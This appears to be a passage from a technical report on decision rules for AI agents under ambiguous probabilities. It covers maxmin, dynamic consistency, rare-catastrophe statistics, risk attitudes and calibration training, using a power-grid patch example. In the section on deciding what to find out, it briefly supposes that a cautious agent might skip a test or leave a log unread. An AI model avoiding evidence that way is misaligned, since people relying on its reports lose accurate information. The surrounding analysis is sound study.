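Maximality and E-admissibility allow the agent to decline bet A and then bet B, even though taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this, and concludes that rational agents must have precise probabilities. Isaac Levi also saw that an agent could decline both bets, but he accepted this.

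Elga considers several ways to avoid declining both bets. The agent could always use the midpoint of its probability range, but that would restore the precision the range was meant to avoid. Declining bet A could narrow the range, making the agent confident enough of rain to accept bet B, but by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make it more confident of rain. The agent could also plan to accept B after declining A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga objects that bet B has the same payoffs whether or not the agent was offered bet A, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

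Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga's objection seems too demanding if it requires an agent to ignore what it has already turned down.

Elga originally thought that maxmin had the same fault, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maxmin agent that looks ahead can see that if it accepts bet A, it will also accept bet B, because the pair guarantees $5. If it declines A, it will decline B too and gain nothing. It therefore takes both. This works only if the agent knows that bet B is coming. An agent that considered each bet only as it arrived would decline both.

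### Why something has to give

Al-Najjar and Weinstein rest part of their case against ambiguity aversion on this aversion to information. In a reply, Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains it as the result of a conflict between two attractive properties:

- Consequentialism means that an agent's choice depends only on what can still happen, and not on past payoffs or on events that did not occur.
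- Dynamic consistency means that the agent remains willing to carry out the plan it thought best at the start.

An agent has both properties only if it obeys Savage's sure-thing principle. The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn violate that principle, so an agent that makes them must relax at least one of the properties. A designer who wants both must restrict the kinds of ambiguity aversion the agent can have.

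Siniscalchi argues that information is valuable even under ambiguity, but so is commitment. With the mystery coin, the agent initially wants to accept whichever bet it gets but knows it would decline if it looked, so it avoids looking in order to keep to its plan. Bradley and Steele compare this kind of foresight to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he couldn't jump overboard when he heard the sirens. If the agent could commit itself in some other way, it would have no reason to avoid looking.

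### Planning the whole policy in advance

A designer could provide that commitment by having the agent choose a complete policy at the start and follow it. The policy "accept whichever bet comes up" is worth 5 cents at every possible bias, so the agent would choose it and could safely look at the fair coin. Free information can never lower the value of the best policy, as judged at the start, because the agent could always choose a policy that ignores the information.

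But this agent gives up consequentialism. When the fair coin assigns it the bet on heads, it accepts a bet that it would have declined if someone had offered it without tossing the fair coin first. Its only reason is that it would also have accepted the bet on tails. Elga's objection applies here too, because the agent would lose nothing it cares about by breaking the plan. The objection matters less for software, because a designer can build it to follow the policy anyway, but an agent that can revise its own policies might drop this one.

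It can also be hard to decide whether the agent should stick to its plan. In the supplier example, a plan to install the patch regardless of supplier has a guaranteed expected value of 0.25 at the start. Once the agent knows the supplier, installing the patch may expose the region to twice the recorded risk. People who live there might reasonably care more about the risk from their own controllers than about an average across both suppliers.

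Planning in advance does not remove the engineer's fee. If the agent treats every weighting as possible, the policy of asking the engineer and then acting on the answer still has a worst-case value of −0.1.

### Rectangular sets

An agent can keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency if its credal set is rectangular, a term Epstein and Schneider (2002) use in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*. A rectangular set includes every combination of the agent's possible beliefs about what it will learn next and its possible beliefs after each thing it might learn. Epstein and Schneider prove that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule.

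In the mystery coin example, every distribution in the original set gives the mystery coin the same bias however the fair coin lands. The rectangular set also includes a distribution in which the mystery coin's chance of heads is 0.4 if the agent gets the bet on heads and 0.6 if it gets the bet on tails. Either bet then loses 6 cents on average, so the agent declines whether or not it has seen the fair coin, and it has no reason to avoid looking. The agent is now consistent, but it gives up the 5 cents and acts as though the mystery coin's bias could depend on how the fair coin lands.

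The change is larger in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where one third of the balls are red. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. The chance that it is not yellow is between one third and 1. If it is not yellow, the chance that it is red is also between one third and 1. A rectangular set combines these ranges freely, so the overall chance of red can be anything from one ninth to 1, even though the agent knows it is exactly one third.

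| Bet | Lowest chance of winning, original set | Lowest chance of winning, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent still prefers red to black, but it now prefers red or yellow to black or yellow, whereas most people choose black or yellow. Rectangularity makes the agent consistent here by discarding the known odds that made ambiguity aversion appealing. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency "may be limiting". Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth ambiguity rule needs a similar condition to have both properties.

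Requiring rectangularity changes nothing in the original patch example. Once the engineer answers, the agent has a single probability of disaster, so any convex set of weights on the three models is already rectangular. In the supplier example, however, a rectangular set would allow both suppliers' controllers to have the higher failure rate, which the records rule out.

### Carrying over what might have happened

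The infra-Bayesian update gives up consequentialism in a more systematic way. As Aryal and colleagues explain, each member of an infra-Bayesian agent's set consists of a weighted probability distribution and an extra number called an offset. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the agent adds their expected value to the offset instead of discarding it:

(λμ, *b*) → (λμL, *b* + λμ((1 − L)*g*))

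Here μ is the distribution, λ is its weight, *b* is the offset and *g* is the payoff. L is 1 for histories that fit the evidence and 0 for all others. The last term is the expected payoff from the histories the evidence has ruled out.

Suppose the agent planned to accept either bet, and the fair coin gives it the bet on heads. The table shows the values in cents, each multiplied by the one-half chance of getting that bet.

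| | If the chance of heads is 0.4 | If the chance of heads is 0.6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over from the bet on tails | 8 | −3 | |
| Total if the agent accepts the bet on heads | 8 − 3 = 5 | −3 + 8 = 5 | 5 |
| Total if the agent declines | 8 | −3 | −3 |

The agent accepts, as planned. A final step rescales the values but does not change their order. If the set contained only one distribution, the amount carried over would be the same whatever the agent did next, so it would not affect the choice, and the update would reduce to Bayes' rule.

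Here the update removes the aversion to information without enlarging the credal set. But the agent's choice now depends on a bet it can no longer receive. Two agents with the same evidence and options could choose differently because of what each would have been offered if the coin had landed the other way. The agent must also keep track of what it would have done then, which is easy with two bets but much harder when managing a power grid.

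When decisions repeat, a worst-case agent can have another reason to investigate. Appel and Kosoy measure a problem's difficulty partly by how much regret the agent risks under models that its actions cannot distinguish from its current beliefs. A good algorithm should either keep this regret low or take actions that help it distinguish the models. The information helps in later rounds, so this reason applies less to a single irreversible patch.

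### Whether exploitation would force agents to maximise expected value

Some writers on AI expect highly capable systems to behave as if they maximise expected utility, and so to abandon rules like maxmin. They argue that an agent that does not maximise expected utility could be exploited through a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss, and that highly capable systems would avoid such losses. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects all three claims needed to make this a useful prediction: that every violation of expected utility maximisation is exploitable, that highly capable systems will never be exploitable, and that we can learn something about their behaviour from the conclusion.

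Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Suppose an agent considers a blackout so bad that no gain could justify any chance of one. It would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blackout, and another to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be a poor use of money, but each payment makes a blackout less likely. The argument from guaranteed losses therefore does not rule out an agent that absolutely refuses to risk catastrophe. It is stronger against maxmin, which satisfies continuity but violates independence. Bales accepts that agents that violate independence can be exploited.

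Bales also doubts that competition removes every weakness of this kind. Many company boards decide by majority vote despite strong competitive pressure, and this can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A weakness does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. Removing it takes computing power and effort that might be better used on other improvements. An agent that obeyed every axiom could still fall for false information or give in to threats.

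Even if the prediction were true, it would be useful only with further assumptions about what an agent values, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but it might value an apple more at the end than at the beginning.

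Bales thinks a weaker claim is more plausible, namely that competitive pressure will push AI systems towards expected-utility behaviour, especially in situations they meet often or where others are likely to exploit them. The examples in this section fit that view. An agent that pays 4 cents not to see the fair coin still expects to gain a cent, and Elga's agent misses a gain without losing any money. Both agents do worse than they could, but the shortfalls seem too small to force every capable agent to adopt a single probability.

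### Deciding what to find out

Dilation poses little risk to an agent that can ask someone which of its models is right. The greater risk is that its credal set is so wide that it will not pay even a small fee for the answer. Agents that investigate for themselves will often get partial answers, such as the supplier's name, which leave them relying on a group with few records instead of a well-documented one. A maxmin agent could then have a reason to skip a test or leave a log unread. If people also relied on the agent to report what it found, the harm would be greater than the loss of 0.25 suggests.

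An agent may do better with different rules for investigating and for acting. Suppose it has learned the supplier's name and can pay 0.1 for that supplier's failure rate. A maxmin agent would refuse, because the rate might be so high that it would abstain anyway. A regret-minimising agent would pay up to 0.5, because abstaining could forgo a gain of 1 and installing the patch could mean an expected loss of 0.5. The agent could therefore use regret to decide whether to buy the information, then maxmin or a robust cap to decide whether to install the patch. Before paying, it should check that at least one possible answer would change its decision under the cautious rule.

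## How wide the range should be when the catastrophe has never happened

Every rule that plans for the worst needs a list of theories or a range of probabilities, and someone has to decide how much to include. Past records mostly settle this for disasters that have happened often, but for one that has never happened they can rule out only fairly high probabilities. The rest of the decision depends on other evidence, what is at stake and who would suffer the loss.

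### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials, each with the same chance *p* of disaster, and no disaster occurs. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about

3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials in which no patient suffered a suspected side effect.

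At the utility, about 300 clean installations would bring the bound down to model C's 1 in 100, about 15,000 would bring it to 1 in 5,000, where ACT breaks even, and about three million would bring it to 1 in 1,000,000. The bound means that if the true chance were higher, the trials would have produced at least one disaster more than 95 per cent of the time. This is different from saying that the true chance is 95 per cent likely to be below the bound.

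The bound also applies only to a single trial. If a developer runs *n* tests without a disaster and then uses the system another *n* times, the tests do not rule out an average of three disasters during that use.

When a task has several steps, the total risk depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task made up of milestones. In one example, the agent tries each of four milestones ten times and always fails. The evaluators want 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 in 100. The test results support this claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

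Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test that finds no harm should shift belief between two possible rates of harm. If 520 test prompts produce no harm, the result favours a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. The same result favours 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. Even 100,000 prompts without harm would favour the lower rate by less than a factor of two if the higher rate was below about 1 in 72,000 and the lower rate was half that.

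More of the same tests would therefore help little with very rare harms. Kaur recommends tests whose results differ sharply between a safe system and a dangerous one. Suppose an inspection of the controllers would miss the hidden dependency 10 per cent of the time if model C were correct, and would wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time if model A were correct. If the inspection finds nothing, the odds of C against A fall by a factor of nine. The agent would need about 220 clean installations to lower the odds by the same amount.

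### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps from checking its design or from how similar systems performed. But they can rarely justify a complete prior, and when no failures have occurred, the result depends heavily on the prior's details. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them specify only the parts of the prior they can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

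An assessor might be 90 per cent confident that a car's failure rate meets an engineering goal, but have no view about how the other 10 per cent of probability is spread over higher rates. Infinitely many priors fit this description, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim under test. It therefore plans for the worst case over a set of priors (a credal set), but evidence about the engineering determines which priors are in the set.

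Let ε be the goal, θ the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets it, and *p* the limit that the assessor wants to certify, which must be higher than ε. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The worst prior puts a probability of θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above *p*, because a bad system is hardest to detect when it only just fails the requirement. For example, the goal might be 1 in 100 million, and the assessor might want 95 per cent confidence in a limit of 1 in 1 million.

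| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 million |
| 0.5 | 3.0 million |
| 0.1 | 5.2 million |

Zhao and colleagues use the rate of fatal accidents per mile as an example. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million if the engineers are already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are only 10 per cent confident.

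The agent at the utility could use the same idea, keeping its weight of 0.90 on model A but allowing the other 0.10 to fall on any higher chance of disaster. After 100 clean installations, the lowest expected value of ACT is −0.96, so a maxmin agent with nobody to ask would abstain. After about 200, it rises above 0 and the agent would install the patch. With a weight of 0.5 on model A, the agent would need about 1,400 clean installations, and with a weight of 0.1, about 5,500. These numbers are all below the 15,000 that the 3/*n* bound requires, because the agent starts with some reason to trust model A.

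Which prior is worst depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes this point generally, and the patch is an example. For the claim that the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 5,000, the worst prior puts the doubtful 0.10 just above 1 in 5,000. An agent that used that prior to calculate the value of ACT after 100 clean installations would get 0.90 instead of −0.96. The worst prior for the value of ACT puts the 0.10 near 1 in 100, a chance low enough that 100 clean installations are still plausible and high enough to greatly reduce the value of ACT. Zhao and colleagues warn that borrowing a worst-case prior from a different question makes the answer too optimistic.

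The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. They find that if the log counts failures without separating the two kinds, even an assessor who tries to use the data conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

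Conservative inference removes the need to invent a whole prior, but choosing θ still takes judgment. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems that later proved safe, with some allowance for poor data. For a new kind of AI agent there may be few similar systems, so θ may be no easier to defend than the weight on model C.

### When conditions change

These figures hold only if the system meets the same conditions after testing as it did during testing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that an agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than when it starts from the prepared points in the test, and the test does not check this.

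Old evidence can still help if the assessor has reason to think the new conditions are no worse. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to certify it there. If the company is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the company is 99 per cent confident, the car needs about 19 million clean miles there. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the strong prior confidence applied only to the first city.

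Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second, because they are evidence that the first city is exceptionally safe, which makes it more likely that the second is worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which extra evidence from the old conditions eventually stops helping but does not hurt. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off.

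A developer may then face the circular problem that *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes. Only wide use can provide enough evidence, but the lack of evidence is a reason not to allow wide use. One response, which Salako and Muhammad mention in their survey of related work, is to deploy in stages and expand as the conservative bounds improve. Stages help when failures are small and separate, but they are less useful for a patch that might be harmless at one substation and cause a blackout only when every substation has it.

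### Shares, experts and stakes

The agents that plan with theories learned from data set the width with a parameter, α or β, that does not depend on the possible loss. The patch example shows why it should. At worst, disaster could be certain under all the theories that the agent ignores. If their combined weight is *w*, including them could lower the expected value of ACT by about 5,000*w*. To be sure that this would not cancel a gain of 1, the agent must keep *w* below 1 in 5,000, so the theories it keeps must cover at least 99.98 per cent of the posterior. If the worst loss were 5, the agent could safely ignore almost 20 per cent.

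A second approach is to ask several experts and keep every estimate they give. Heal and Millner show twenty published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. The distributions differ considerably, although all come from respected groups. Heal and Millner argue that averaging them would be a mistake because the groups share data and physical assumptions, so their estimates are not independent. Forecasts of how the economy will respond to a much warmer climate also can't be weighted by past accuracy, as election polls can, because nobody has a comparable record for them.

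Keeping all the estimates avoids averaging them but creates other problems. Experts who share a mistake will produce a range that is too narrow. If three engineers all rely on the same faulty records, for example, none of them will give model C enough weight. A single extreme opinion can also determine what the agent does, so someone has to decide who counts as an expert. Suppose the three engineers' weights on C run from 0.001 to 0.05, and a maxmin agent would pay to ask for an inspection. If a fourth engineer says 0.95, the agent will abstain without asking, whatever the other three think.

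A third approach is to widen the range as the stakes rise. In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that an agent should rate each probability distribution by how reliable the information behind it is, drop those below some minimum, and apply maxmin to the rest. A more cautious agent sets a lower minimum and so keeps more distributions. The decision theorist Brian Hill later proposed that an agent should use a larger set of distributions for a more important decision. The sets are nested, and the agent is more confident that the larger ones contain the truth.

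Suppose the agent is fairly confident that the weight on model C is at most 0.015, and very confident that it is at most 0.05. If the agent has nobody to ask, the lowest expected value of ACT is 0.20 over the smaller set of weights and −1.55 over the larger one. An agent that used the smaller set for all losses would install the patch, but one that used the larger set for losses above 1,000 would not.

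In Hill's theory, an agent's beliefs don't depend on what it stands to lose. The series of sets stays the same and only the standard of proof changes, much as a court demands stronger evidence to convict someone of a crime than to settle a debt. This seems the most sensible of the three approaches, since it lets an agent act freely in small matters without being reckless in large ones. But a designer still has to choose how quickly the standard rises with the stakes. The agent could also evade the standard by splitting a decision into stages, as it could with multiplier preferences and caps on single actions, so the designer would have to measure the stakes of the whole project.

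### What precautions cost

The width of the range also determines how much an agent will give up for safety. If the range included every weighting of models A, B and C, a maxmin agent with nobody to ask would refuse the patch unless it saved more than 50. If the range also included a theory on which disaster was certain, the agent would refuse the patch if it saved less than 5,000.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that following worst-case rules can mean giving up very large benefits, and that precautions can be expensive and create uncertain risks of their own. For example, taking controllers out of service for an inspection might cause an outage. Nearly every rule favors avoiding a catastrophe when that means giving up very little. Maximin, the general rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, therefore makes a difference mainly when precautions require large sacrifices,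 and it is harder to defend in those cases.

Costs also add up over many hazards. An agency that spent whatever it took to prevent each catastrophe of unknown probability might have no money left to deal with serious harms that were 90 per cent likely. The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap-bandit experiment similarly lost reward because it kept choosing the worse arm, even though almost all of the worlds were safe.

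Sunstein adds that complete ignorance of the odds is rare. People can often say, for example, that a probability is between 1 and 5 per cent. He rejects the common objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because the objection itself assumes that the probabilities are known.

Supporters of maximin have also limited where it applies. The philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable when three conditions all hold: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who applied these conditions to climate change, added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein similarly thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it does not require giving up much.

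The patch fits these conditions fairly well, because the utility would give up a small saving to avoid weeks without power. It would fit less well if it repaired a serious fault.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution when the agent can expect to learn more. Heal and Millner cite work from 1974 on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. If other utilities were installing the same patch, the agent could wait for their results. With a weight of 0.90 on model A, it would need about 200 clean installations. While it waited, it would lose only the savings from the patch. The first utility to install the patch could not rely on this argument.

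### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Planning for the worst is simplest when one option is known to be safe. Suppose instead that attackers may have found a flaw in the old software that the patch removes. The chance that leaving the flaw in place will cause the same blackout is at least 1 in 1,000,000, but nobody knows the upper limit well.

| Highest plausible chance of a blackout with the old software | Worst value of ABSTAIN | Worst value of ACT | Maxmin choice |
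|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | −25 | −49 | ABSTAIN |
| 1 in 50 | −100 | −49 | ACT |

The decision now depends on two upper limits, both for events that have never happened. An agent that looked harder for ways the patch could fail than for ways the old software could fail would widen the patch's range more, which would bias it towards keeping the old software. If the agent accepted that either option could make a blackout certain, the two worst cases would be almost equally bad, and the rule would give hardly any guidance.

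Asking the engineer doesn't help if the upper limit for the old software is 1 in 50. The engineer can tell the agent which model of the patch is right, but even under model C the agent would prefer the patch's 1 in 100 risk to the old software's possible 1 in 50. Information about the flaw would be more useful. The agent might also have a fourth option, such as disconnecting the controllers from outside networks while people investigate.

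A Bayesian agent also has this problem, because it has to assign a single probability to an attack and another to model C. The usual advice to choose the safe default helps only if someone has first compared the dangers of acting and waiting with equal care.

### Whose attitude the agent should apply

People who agree on the range can still disagree about how much caution it calls for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two ways to think about an AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user, so it should copy the user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good results, so its developer may set its attitude to risk or offer a menu of attitudes. The paper compares this menu to the portfolios that pension funds offer, which can be cautious or aggressive but not so extreme that experts would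 refuse to endorse them.

Letting users choose from a menu of risk attitudes suits decisions in which the user bears the loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an agent that distributes power on an electric grid as an extreme case, because its choices affect millions of people. The utility saves money if the patch works, but residents lose power if it fails, so the utility's attitude to risk seems a poor guide. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that, to protect others, developers can limit which attitudes users may choose.

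The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that when you act on someone else's behalf, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume they are as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. For a group, you should follow its most cautious reasonable member. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but doesn't need it to repair the belts and arrive late.

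Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain can also harm people. An investor whose adviser was too timid has lost a chance at something valuable, and treating that as less important than an ordinary loss already assumes strong risk aversion. The objection has some force for investments but less for the patch, where the residents gain little and never agreed to the gamble. But if the old software is dangerous too, Buchak's rule does not determine which option the most cautious resident would choose.

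A person's attitude to risk also does not determine their attitude to ambiguity. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, treats the two as independent. A resident might accept a known 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout but object to a chance that could be anything up to 1 in 100. A developer that asked people only about known odds would not learn about this objection.

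### Many copies, one policy

The right choice can depend on whose attitude counts, even when everyone wants the same outcome. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a talk on work in progress. An AI agent may act for a low-level agent, such as its user, or a high-level one, such as its designer or a regulator.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue service can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A human coordinator who faces this choice once might reasonably take the certain rescue. But the designer of an AI agent decides how it will choose every time. Over 100 independent cases, the certain option saves 100 people and the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than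 100. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its designer should be neutral about risk in each case, while one acting for its user may need to be cautious.

She finds neither perspective clearly right. Letting users choose respects reasonable disagreement, and users have to live with the consequences. But designers determine thousands of choices at once, and they would find it hard to ignore an overall result that was almost certainly worse. Users and designers can't simply share the decision either, because they first have to agree whether they are deciding about one case or all of them.

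Thoma assumes that the odds are known and the cases are independent. Ambiguity can reverse her result, because copies of one system may all be wrong about the same thing. Suppose 1,000 copies of the agent install the patch at 1,000 utilities, with the original weights on models A, B and C. The average number of blackouts is 0.11 whether or not the cases are independent, but the distribution is very different if they are not.

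| | Each utility has its own model, independently | The same model is right everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one blackout | About 10% | About 2% |
| What happens if model C is right | One utility faces a 1 in 100 chance | About 10 regions lose power on average |

Evaluating many installations together can justify more caution than evaluating one, because repetition averages out the luck of each installation but not a shared mistake about the model. An agent that followed the smooth ambiguity rule with *a* = 0.01 and had nobody to ask would value its installation at 0.30 and go ahead. If the developer applied the same rule and *a* to all 1,000 linked installations together, it would value each at about −48.5 and forbid them.

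An expected-value maximiser would give the same answer at both levels if the losses add up. Adding them may understate the harm, since ten regions without power at once could be more than ten times as bad as one if they normally rely on each other for help.

The same concern applies to rules that widen the range as the stakes rise, because each copy of the agent sees only one installation, and many routine decisions will look too small to need the wider range. The developer can usually see better than any copy or user how many times the agents will make the same choice and whether one error could affect them all. The developer could let a few copies act first and hold back the rest until the results are in, although the people served by the first few utilities would bear more of the risk.

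## Training a model to know how uncertain its harm estimates are

Every rule for choosing under uncertainty needs estimates of harm. If the AI model behind the agent gives model C a weight of at most 0.0001, or leaves it out, even a maxmin agent will install the patch. Training models to state more accurate probabilities works fairly well for events that happen often. It is much harder to train them to estimate the chance of a disaster they have never seen, or to detect that their list of explanations is incomplete.

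### Calibration and scoring rules

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, 20 per cent of the patches that it gives a 20 per cent chance of a minor fault should have one. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if the model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probability.

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *a* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the average penalty is

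*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p*. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, has a penalty of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The table gives average penalties for an event with a true probability of 0.2.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute difference |
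|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Infinite | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The absolute difference between *q* and *a* is not a proper penalty. A model trained to minimise it would report 0 for every event with a probability below one half, including disasters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recently proposed training rewards are also improper, so they do not necessarily encourage calibration.

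### Why the scores miss rare disasters

Even a proper scoring rule does little to train a model to get very small probabilities right. The next table shows how much an error adds to the average penalty.

| True probability | Stated probability | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0004 |

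The Brier score penalises a model 100 times more for saying 0.6 instead of 0.5 than for mistaking model C's chance of disaster for model A's. Under the given utility, the second mistake would change the value of ACT by 50. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors, but a model that understates a risk receives almost all of the penalty on the rare occasions when the disaster happens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ runs, so the data provide little direct training signal. It would take about 100,000 runs to produce ten examples of a 1 in 10,000 event.

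Researchers often report the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, usually ten, and average the gap between stated probability and actual frequency, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. With ten bins of equal width, all probabilities below 10 per cent share one bin. An error of 0.03 is very good by current standards, but it is 300 times as large as a 1 in 10,000 chance.

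A calibrated model can also be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states the overall frequency. If 90 per cent of a utility's controllers were type A, 9 per cent type B and 1 per cent type C, an agent that gave every patch the overall 0.00011 chance of disaster would be perfectly calibrated. If it had nobody to ask, it would install the patch on every controller, including type C.

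One way to estimate a small probability is to break it into larger ones. If a run has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of four successive warning levels, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing them all, and each step is common enough to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea to estimate the chance that a language model produces a particular harmful output, for probabilities as low as one in a billion. It also introduces proper scoring rules for such small probabilities. This works because researchers can run a language model as often as they like. They can't do that with a real power grid, and a simulated grid would contain model C's hidden dependency only if someone had put it there.

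### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers often train language models by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model then loses nothing by guessing confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* with each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from its reward:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model says so, its average reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately.

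The logarithmic score would not work here. A model with a 40 per cent chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. This problem need not arise for a separate program that only estimates harm, because it has no answer to get wrong deliberately.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

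| | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar questions: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar questions: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It still halved the calibration error on unfamiliar questions, but the remaining error was seven times as large as on familiar ones. An agent facing a new kind of catastrophe would be answering unfamiliar questions.

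*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a similar reward to an agent that needs many steps to finish a task. At every step, the agent states the probability that it will eventually succeed. It makes six attempts at each training task, and the reward compares every stated probability with the outcome of that attempt.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, four versions of this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, while an agent that always gave a confidence of 5.7 per cent would have scored 0.054.

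The agents also became better at recognising which tasks they would fail. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 meaning chance. At the first step, the agents' AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. They did not become better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, although an agent in a second simulation, TextWorld, did improve at this during the first few steps.

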